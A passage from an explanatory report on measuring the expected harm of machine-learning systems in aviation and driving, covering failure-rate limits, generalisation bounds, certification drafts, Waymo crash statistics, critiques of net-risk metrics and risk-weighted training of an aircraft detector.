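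Setting the harm of a catastrophe higher than 100 reduces the conflict between expected harm and the limits but doesn't remove it. Above about 808, System 2 has the lower expected harm. The limits suggest a value of 10,000, since they allow major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophes. Even at that value, a system with 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour and no major failures has an expected harm of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, while a system at 90% of both limits has 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The system that breaks the catastrophe limit therefore still has the lower expected harm. Such pairs of systems exist for any finite harm value, because an average always allows fewer small failures to offset more large ones.

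The average isn't obviously wrong in that last case. The forbidden system has slightly more catastrophes but far fewer major failures, and some people would reasonably prefer it. Separate limits have other weaknesses. A limit on each function doesn't limit the total, so an aircraft with 100 functions, each failing catastrophically at 10⁻⁹ per hour, could have a catastrophe about once every 10 million hours. The limits also give no reason to choose the less harmful of two systems that both meet them.

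A designer can use both. Let r_k(h) be the rate at which model h causes failures of severity k, and let ρ_k be the highest rate allowed. The aim is then to

minimise E[L(X, h(X), Y)] subject to r_k(h) ≤ ρ_k for every severity k

This seems close to what the workgroup was asking for. It rules out System 1 whatever the harm values are, and it ranks the remaining systems. It also allows for the possibility that no available model is good enough. To apply it, though, engineers need to know how often the model fails in use, and they have only its error rate on a dataset.

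### Why the guarantee needs 10¹⁵ examples

Statistical learning theory has results, called generalisation bounds, that limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training examples. Delseny and colleagues try one that goes back to Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. With N independent training examples, the gap between the two error rates is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

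C₁ × √(V / N) + C₂ × √(log(1/ε) / N)

C₁ and C₂ are constants. V is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of the family of models that training chooses from. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family contains a model matching every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels.

The workgroup asks how many examples would bring the gap down to 0.00001 for a deep network with a V of 100,000. Taking C₁ as 1 and looking only at the first term,

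√(100,000 / N) = 0.00001

Squaring both sides gives 100,000 / N = 10⁻¹⁰, so N = 10¹⁵. The second term hardly matters, since an ε of 1% would add less than a hundredth of the permitted gap if C₂ is also 1. A camera taking 30 images a second would need about a million years to collect 10¹⁵ images. Most of them would be near copies of the one before, and the theorem requires independent examples.

The method is impractical even for small networks. For the workgroup's example of a tiny network with 301 parameters and a V of 301, the same calculation gives 3 trillion examples. The theorem also concerns the zero-one loss on yes-or-no questions, so it would limit the error rate rather than the expected harm. Delseny and colleagues call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, though they note that researchers have proved tighter bounds for some cases.

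In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", but similarly accepts that for neural networks these bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. The paper's version of the formula has an extra logarithm, which would raise the workgroup's figure to about 2.7 × 10¹⁶.

EASA also mentions that one can avoid this problem by deriving a bound from a large separate test set. The original theorem needs so many examples because its bound has to hold for every model that training might have picked. With a test set that played no part in training or choosing the model, the bound only has to hold for one model. If that model makes no errors on 300,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.00001. Collecting and labelling that many images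 is a lot of work, but some companies could do it.

So sampling is less of an obstacle than the figure of 10¹⁵ suggests. Both methods also assume that the examples come from the operating distribution, which is a harder problem. Delseny and colleagues imagine a detector that misses one pedestrian in a million test cases. Its true miss rate could be nearly five times as high because of chance alone. If the test images contain no snow, the miss rate in snow could be anything, and more images of dry roads won't reveal it.

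### From errors per image to failures per hour

Even a trustworthy error rate is in the wrong units. Machine-learning engineers count errors per image, and safety engineers count failures per hour of operation. Delseny and colleagues convert one into the other by estimating how often the model has something to recognise:

failures per hour = errors per obstacle × obstacles per hour

The white paper gives the example of a detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, a car might meet an obstacle every minute, so the detector would fail 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 times per hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, the car might meet one obstacle an hour, so the detector would fail 0.001 times per hour. If each failure causes an average harm of 100, expected harm is 6 per hour in the city and 0.1 per hour in the countryside, but 0.1 per obstacle in both. A figure for expected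 harm therefore means little unless it specifies the unit, such as per hour or per obstacle, and where the model will be used.

The calculation is per obstacle, but a camera takes many images of each one. Suppose a missed pedestrian becomes dangerous only if the miss lasts for ten images in a row, and the detector misses the pedestrian in one image in a thousand. If the errors were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If whatever hides the pedestrian in one image also hides them in the next nine, the probability stays at 0.001. The probability for real errors lies somewhere between, and engineers can't work it out from the error rate per image alone. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which need a separate rate because they can happen when there is no obstacle. Its result is a number of failures, so engineers need something like crash records to estimate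 injuries.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour in the city would allow one failure in 60 billion obstacles. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three situations. If a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, careful engineering of the model won't help, and the system needs a separate safeguard to filter out the model's errors. If the error rate is close to the acceptable risk, the model's errors and its engineers' mistakes both matter, and their combined risk must stay within the limit. If the error rate is far below the acceptable risk, the existing standards are enough.

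The city detector is clearly in the first situation, and its safeguard could let through only one failure in 60 million. One option is to add a second, different detector, so that the car misses an obstacle only when both fail. If each fails on one obstacle in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. But if fog causes a tenth of each detector's failures and always makes both fail, they fail together on about one in 10,000. The workgroup accepts that engineers find it hard to show how different two trained models are. It also mentions pairing a model with conventional software that checks for unsafe behaviour, although people often use machine learning because no conventional program does the job as well.

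### Where aviation standards stand at the end of 2026

The main technical standard for machine learning in aviation, which will be named both ARP6983 and ED-324, is still a draft. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish standards for the industry, has worked on the subject since 2019. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026, according to the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

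The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only functions at assurance level C or lower. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through C, where it could be major, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In the workgroup's terms, the draft would cover a function whose worst error is needless braking but not one that could miss a pedestrian.

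The presentation doesn't mention loss functions. Developers must still assess the hazards of each function, which determines how much evidence they have to produce. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee also rejects the idea that a finished model is a partly random component. It considers a model in service to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That amounts to setting an acceptable error rate, which Delseny and colleagues had wanted in the specification.

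In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to record which loss function they chose and how it relates to their performance metrics, but doesn't ask them to include harm in it. EASA instead addresses harm through the safety requirements for the whole system, which determine how well the model has to perform. The applicant reports the test results back to the people who assess the system's safety. A developer could satisfy this with cross-entropy, as long as the finished model performed well enough.

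There is a good case for letting developers choose how to meet the requirement. If an independent test shows that a model misses few enough pedestrians, the developer's choice of loss function makes no difference to pedestrians' safety. Developers might meet the requirement by weighting misses more heavily in training or by lowering the threshold for braking afterwards. But a developer who has met it has no duty to reduce harm further.

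EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. It published them in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that in September the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal for particular areas of aviation was to follow. In June EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no person present. In a September summary of its approach, EASA (2026) lists data quality, robustness testing, monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment as parts of AI assurance, but doesn't list a loss that measures harm.

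For now, regulators are keeping machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions. EASA will not at first accept machine-learning models in components at levels A or B, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US Federal Aviation Administration has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can reject, and the function is at level D.

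## Measuring expected harm in driving: test scenarios and crash records

A company that has built a driving system can estimate the system's expected harm by running it on test cases or by letting it drive and counting the crashes. Testing can happen before anyone gets hurt, but engineers have to decide which situations to test and how common each one is. Crash records come from real roads, but the worst crashes are so rare that a fleet may drive for years before engineers can learn much about them from its record.

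### Averaging over scenes and disturbances

In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues at Volkswagen and the company Neurocat set out a testing method. Their main use case was choosing the model that interprets a self-driving car's camera images.

A camera rarely delivers a perfect picture of the street. There may be rain on the lens or noise in the sensor, or someone may have tampered with a road sign. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore take two averages. For each scene x they average the harm over the possible disturbances δ, and then they average the result over scenes:

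ρ(h) = E over x of [ E over δ of L(x, h(x + δ), y) ]

This is the expected harm described earlier, with the disturbances made explicit. It differs from the usual measures of a model's robustness. One is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the model's answer, which leaves out how likely that disturbance is and how much harm the wrong answer would do. Another is the harm from the worst disturbance in some set, which suits disturbances chosen by a clever attacker but not those that occur by chance, such as bad weather.

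Nobody can calculate the double average exactly, so Schwerdtner and colleagues use a Monte Carlo estimate, which means drawing random samples and averaging them. With n scenes and m disturbances, the estimate is

ρ̂ = (1 / (n × m)) × the sum of L(xᵢ, h(xᵢ + δⱼ), yᵢ) over every i and j

With 1,000 scenes and 50 disturbances, the engineers run the model 50,000 times. These runs take most of the computation, so the engineers store every result in a table, with an entry for each combination of harm function, scene and disturbance. To get the figure for fog, they average the fog entries. If they later add snow, they only need to run the snow tests.

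The overall figure is a weighted sum of the figures for the separate scenarios:

ρ̂ = α₁ × ρ̂₁ + α₂ × ρ̂₂ + … , where the weights α add up to 1

Each weight is meant to reflect how often the scenario occurs in use. The separate figures also help developers find faults. If a model misses pedestrians mainly in rain, they can check whether the training images included enough rain.

### A trial on twenty image classifiers

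Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had 72 or 114 layers and differed in how they were trained. The disturbances included changes in brightness and contrast, random noise, artificial rain and fog, and images altered by three kinds of attack.

The separately stored results showed that replacing cross-entropy with a different training loss made the networks much more robust to attacks but hardly changed their robustness to other disturbances. A single score would have hidden this difference. Adding noisy or altered images to the training data helped against both attacks and random noise.

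However, the trial didn't measure harm. A result counted as 1 if the disturbance changed the predicted class and 0 if it didn't, so a change from cat to dog counted the same as a change from cat to lorry. A change of class isn't always an error, since a network that misclassified the clean image might classify the disturbed one correctly. The overall score was a plain average of the separate figures, not weighted by likelihood.

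Schwerdtner and colleagues considered a damage function for driving beyond their scope, but they explained why counting wrong pixels isn't enough. Missing a pedestrian who is standing where the car can't drive matters less than missing one on what the model takes to be clear road. Their trial therefore showed that the calculation works, but others would still have to supply the harm values and the weights.

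### How much depends on the weights

Suppose engineers have tested a model in three kinds of weather and have a harm function they trust.

| | Share of driving | Expected harm per scene | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00090 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00235 |

Fog makes up 1% of the driving but accounts for 43% of the expected harm. If the true shares are 89% for clear weather and 2% for fog, the total expected harm rises by 42% to 0.00334, even though the model is the same.

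An error of one percentage point is easy to make. If the engineers looked at 100 random days and found one foggy day, the true share of foggy days could plausibly be anything from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the share of clear days changes to make up the difference, the total could be anywhere from about 0.0014 to 0.0068.

The harm in fog is also hard to estimate. Suppose the figure of 0.1 comes from one failure per 1,000 foggy scenes, with a harm of 100. A test on 1,000 foggy scenes has a 37% chance of including no failures, and the engineers would then record a harm of zero. Testing each scenario separately helps because the engineers can test 100,000 foggy scenes and still give fog a weight of 0.01. A random sample of all driving would need about 10 million scenes to include as many foggy ones. But separate testing only helps if the artificial fog affects the model in the same way as real fog.

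It also covers only situations that somebody thought to list. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that instead generates whole streets of traffic and lets crashes arise from how the vehicles interact. The researchers tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or about once every 240 miles, which is more than 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure leaves out mistakes in perception. It is also hard to know how far to trust a simulated rate without real crash data for the same software.

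### From impact speed to injury

A crash rate alone doesn't measure expected harm, because it counts a scraped bumper and a fatal collision equally. Engineers account for severity with injury-risk functions, which convert the physical details of an impact into a probability of injury.

The most common input is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. A simple formula, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) credits to Joksch, gives the probability that a collision between two vehicles kills someone:

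P ≈ (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with Δv in metres per second

At a delta-v of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the probability of death is about 1%. Doubling the delta-v to 20 metres per second multiplies the probability by 16, to about 16%. With a harm of 8,000 for a death, as in the earlier example, the expected harm from deaths rises from 79 to 1,261.

A collision is more dangerous for the people in the lighter vehicle. If a two-tonne car runs into a stationary one-tonne car at 15 metres per second and they move off together, the light car's speed changes by 10 metres per second and the heavy car's by 5. Joksch's formula gives a 1% risk of death for the light car's driver and 0.06% for the heavy car's.

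More detailed functions use logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve. Each injury level on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (life-threatening) has its own curve, and the curves differ between frontal and rear-end collisions. Engineers can combine the curves for the two vehicles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this by assuming that injuries in the two cars are independent once the speed changes are known. If the chance of a serious injury is 10% in one car and 5% in the other, the chance of at least one serious injury is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

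These curves can be unreliable at the extremes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) reports that one published curve for injuries of any severity is inconsistent with the curves for worse injuries when delta-v is above 85 km/h.

The direction of impact also matters. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) gives the most weight to a car's front hitting another car's side, then to frontal collisions, then to rear ones. The researchers chose these weights themselves.

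A severity score based on injury probabilities can also jump when expected harm barely changes. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring perception systems, calculates a pedestrian's chances of injury and death from the speed and direction of impact, then sorts the results into bands. If a collision has a 60% chance of killing or seriously injuring the pedestrian, the score is 0.48 when the chance of death alone is 49%, but 0.80 when it is 50%. Multiplying each probability by the harm of that outcome avoids this jump.

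### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of real-world evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, and adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

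The table gives the number of crashes that Waymo's published percentages imply. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exactly known.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
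| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals allow only for chance. They don't include any error in the human rate itself.

These results let us compare expected harm without agreeing on harm values. Waymo's 183 crashes include 3 serious and 180 minor ones, while the human figure of 1,024 includes 58 serious and 966 minor ones. If a serious crash is 10 times as harmful as a minor one, Waymo's expected harm is 86% lower than the human figure. At 100 times, it is 93% lower. For any ratio above 1, it is between 82% and 95% lower.

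But the serious category includes deaths, which may be far more harmful than the rest. Suppose 3 of the 58 expected crashes would have killed someone, which is about what the national death rate implies for this mileage. With a harm of 500 for a serious injury and 8,000 for a death, those 3 would supply nearly half of the harm in that category. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, so we can't tell how much of that harm its cars avoid. The data also include only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that injures five people counts the same as one that injures one.

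The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions; at the human rate, they would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 at the human rate, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) earlier found a similar pattern at 56.7 million miles, with no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

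Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so independent studies are valuable. *Rise of the machines* (2026) is one, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the company reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates this way, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

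### Why deaths take 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

Let F be the probability of a death in one mile. The probability of driving n miles with no deaths is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, F would be 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To be 95% confident that it is safer, n has to be large enough that such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

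(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over that distance, so there is a 5% chance that they would cause none. The same reasoning gave the figure of 300,000 test images in the discussion of aircraft. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that companies could not establish that cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

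Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million target. The total was a little over 220 million in March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet should have passed the target in July. That target applies only if there were no deaths. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

A record with no deaths would also show only that the death rate is below the human average, not how far below. Waymo's cars seem to prevent 95% of serious injuries. If they also prevent 95% of deaths, it would take 5.5 billion miles without a death to show it. If a death rate is close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

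Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to report a separate result for deaths, so it points to a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in place of one driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

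### Unreported crashes and the choice of benchmark

The figure of 1.09 is a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. It is also from 2013, and the rate has since risen. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the American rate at 1.20 by 2024. At that rate, the requirement would fall from 275 million miles to 250 million. At the British rate of about one death per 192 million miles, it would be 575 million.

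Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, object to the units as well. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A taxi company counts each of its own crashed cars, so comparing its rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make it look twice as bad as equally careful humans.

People also fail to report many crashes, while companies have had to report even trivial ones. American officials estimate that the police never hear about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this, which favours its own cars, but without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so if people leave some of those unreported, the table understates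 the improvement.

Waymo's count of serious crashes could be too low, because it relies on police reports and Waymo lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

San Francisco shows how much the benchmark can matter. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. The insurance institute's study found the smallest reduction in police-reportable crashes there, at 35%, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. Teoh and colleagues also used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis spend most of their time and where people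 crash more often. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but it makes the result depend on a model of how risk varies between streets.

Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent today. It is less useful for judging how well the computer drives, because the improvement might come partly from newer brakes and airbags. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re therefore also compared the taxis with recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

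Streetsblog argues that human driving is too low a standard. Drivers die at about ten times the rate of public transport passengers, so a passenger who switches from a bus to a robotaxi may be worse off. Robotaxis also drive around empty, and a crash rate per mile doesn't reflect the added risk from those extra miles. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. This reply fails for miles that replace a bus ride, but it understates Waymo's case for miles that replace human driving. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the taxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

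### Old software in the average

Waymo pools the results from every version of its software since the service began. Separating them would leave too little data on each version. Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 4.3 serious crashes. Even if the new version had none, its engineers could say with 95% confidence only that its rate was at least 30% below the human one.

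Scanlon and colleagues accept that an all-time average becomes less informative about the cars now on the road as total mileage grows. They discuss using a rolling window of only the most recent miles, which follows the current software more closely but gives wider uncertainty intervals.

A good record also can't rule out that the next update will make the cars worse, as *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out. A bad update would affect the whole fleet at once. The confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for separate human drivers but less so for thousands of copies of one program. For example, a power cut that disables traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of cars on the same evening.

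### Koopman's objection to the average

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks lower average harm would not be enough even if the data were perfect. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat it as one requirement among several. They imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths, but every person the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Average harm falls in both cases, but most people would still want the cars off the road until someone fixed the fault.

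The school bus example is about shifting risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall in which driverless cars save 1,000 car occupants and kill 100 more pedestrians. Expected harm falls if every death counts equally. It would rise if a designer counted a pedestrian's death as more than ten times as harmful as an occupant's, but few people believe that it is. Koopman and Widen object that the public is unlikely to accept more harm to an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one, even if total harm falls.

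When a driver runs a red light and kills someone, courts don't accept decades of careful driving as an excuse for negligence. Koopman and Widen argue that the company behind a computer driver should face the same standard. American regulators already act on patterns of dangerous behaviour without asking whether a car is safer overall. For example, they oversaw a recall of one driving system because it rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

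Some harms don't appear in crash records. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. A car that stops because its software can't determine what to do may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured someone, but the delays carried a risk that collision counts leave out. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. In a talk the same year, Koopman (2024) proposed that risk should cover patterns of losses as well as single losses, and reflect how much the consequences matter to the people concerned.

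Waymo's figures are evidence against part of the objection. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so there is no sign that Waymo's passengers are safer at the expense of any of these groups. Koopman and Widen also worry about cars that brake unpredictably and get hit from behind, with the other driver taking the blame. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit its cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. But there is too little data to judge the risk to smaller groups, such as children near school buses or firefighters at the scene of an emergency.

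Another reply is that if driverless cars are already slightly safer than human drivers and improve with experience, keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect means more deaths in the meantime. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises this possibility, but also warns that a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry. In that case, ignoring the public's objections to particular kinds of crash could cause more deaths than it prevents. The argument also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when the company could fix it without withdrawing the cars.

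Koopman and Widen accept that lower net harm is necessary, so their objection is to using the average alone. A designer can deal with shifted risk by adding limits, as with the separate limits for each severity of failure in aviation. Let H_g(h) be the expected harm to group g from model h, and let B_g be the harm that human drivers cause that group over the same miles. The aim is then to

minimise E[L(X, h(X), Y)] subject to H_g(h) ≤ B_g for every group g

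This would rule out Goodall's example whatever the harm values are. Someone still has to choose the groups, and the smaller they are, the more miles it takes to check each limit.

Negligence is harder to include in a measure of expected harm. Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction usually harms nobody, so its expected harm is tiny. A designer could add a large penalty for it, but the total would then no longer measure harm. It seems better to make obeying stop signs a separate requirement and test it directly, which takes a few thousand junctions instead of hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

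## Aircraft collision avoidance: adding collision risk to the training loss

Crash records show how much harm a finished system has done, but they come too late to use in training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) used a model of the whole system's behaviour to calculate the harm of each possible error in advance, then trained a detector with the result. Their main example was a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid others in flight.

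ACAS X, an accepted international standard for aircraft collision avoidance, already includes expected harm in its decision rule. Its predecessor, TCAS, which most airliners carry, follows hand-written rules for when pilots should climb or descend. ACAS X instead uses a table of the expected penalty for every manoeuvre in every situation, and recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the designers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. The designers spent 15 months adjusting the system to balance safety against needless alerts.

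An aircraft with no pilot also needs a way to see other aircraft, such as a camera and a trained detector. The detector will miss some of them, and the harm from a miss depends on what happens next.

### How a missed aircraft leads to a near collision

In Corso and colleagues' simulation, a camera takes a picture every second and a detector searches it for another aircraft, called the intruder. If the detector finds one, the system queries the intruder electronically for its position and speed. A controller loosely modelled on ACAS X then orders a climb, a descent or no change. Both aircraft move, and the camera takes the next picture.

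If the detector misses the intruder, the controller does nothing about it. That may not matter with 30 seconds left, because the detector will get more chances. With less time left, the same error can cause a collision.

To measure this, Corso and colleagues replaced the detector with a simple model of its errors. Let y be the true situation, including the difference in altitude and the time left before the aircraft meet. Let e be the error, which is 0 if the detector finds the intruder and 1 if it misses. The risk function ρ(y, e) gives the future harm from making error e in situation y. It is like the harm functions described earlier, except that the designers calculate most of it instead of asking people for a value.

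Someone still has to choose the cost of each final outcome. Corso and colleagues chose one that measures closeness rather than injury. It is 150 minus the vertical distance in metres between the aircraft when they meet, so a direct hit has a cost of 150 and passing 100 metres apart has a cost of 50.

### Working backwards from the collision

The cost arises only at the end of an encounter. Dynamic programming finds the cost of earlier errors by working backwards from the end, one step at a time.

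In a simplified example, two aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude. One has a detector with a 50% chance of finding the other, the intruder, at each step. Once the detector finds the intruder, its aircraft climbs 50 metres per step until the two have passed. They need 100 metres of separation, and anything less incurs a penalty of 100.

With one step left, the aircraft can climb only 50 metres, so the cost is 100 whatever the detector does. With two steps left, a detection prevents the collision, while a miss leaves one step, so the cost is 100. With three steps left, a miss leaves two steps and an even chance of detection, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. With four steps left, a miss has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.

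| Steps left | Cost after a detection | Expected cost after a miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The real calculation covered 41 differences in altitude, 21 vertical speeds, 42 times and 3 previous instructions, or about 108,000 combinations. It also allowed for small random changes in vertical speed. Corso and colleagues estimated the chance of detection in each situation by running an ordinary detector on 10,000 images. Once they had these estimates, the dynamic programming took less than ten seconds on one processor.

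### Moving from the average to the worst case

The expected cost is only as good as the detection probabilities behind it, and those came from an existing detector. A new one will make different errors. Corso and colleagues therefore calculated the whole distribution of future costs and used its conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a future cost Z and a number α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(Z) = the average of Z over the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes

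At α = 0, this covers every outcome and equals the ordinary expected cost. As α approaches 1, it covers only the worst outcome.

In the example, a miss with four steps left leads to a collision a quarter of the time. A collision has a cost of 100 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, so the expected cost is 25. With α = 0.5, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. Half of those are collisions, so the CVaR is 50. With α = 0.75, it averages only the worst quarter, which are all collisions, and rises to 100.

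*RCSP* (2026), which applies CVaR to robot navigation, argues for this middle course. If a planner considers only the worst of many simulated futures, one unlikely simulation can determine what the robot does, whereas if it averages them, many harmless futures can outweigh a few collisions. The scale for α is reversed between the two papers, and in *RCSP* α = 1 gives the average.

### Adding the risk to the loss

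Corso and colleagues train the model on the sum of an ordinary loss and the risk of its error:

training loss = ℓ(h(x), y) + λ × ρ_α(y, e)

The number λ sets how much the risk counts in the loss. The first term pushes every error towards zero, while the second pushes the remaining errors in less harmful directions.

Their practice problem shows why the direction of an error matters. A motor balances an inverted pendulum, which is a pole that falls over unless it is actively kept upright, and a small neural network estimates the pole's angle and speed from camera images. If the pole leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes it back towards upright. If the network estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pole keeps falling. Both estimates have a squared error of 0.04, but the second is much riskier.

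The aircraft detector needed one more change because detection is a yes-or-no decision. The detector outputs a confidence score q between 0 and 1 and reports an aircraft if q is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, raising q from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the decision, so the risk stays the same. Like the zero-one loss, this risk term therefore can't guide training.

Corso and colleagues solved this by drawing a straight line between the risk of a detection and the risk of a miss:

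ρ_α(y, q) = q × ρ_α(y, 0) + (1 − q) × ρ_α(y, 1)

With three steps left in the simplified example, the expected cost is 50 × (1 − q). Raising q from 0.30 to 0.31 now lowers it from 35 to 34.5. The slope is steepest where a detection makes the most difference, so the training loss rewards higher confidence most in those situations.

### Choosing which images to train on

Corso and colleagues also used the risk function to choose training images. The weight of a situation is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error:

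w(y) = max over e of ρ_α(y, e) − ρ_α(y, 0)

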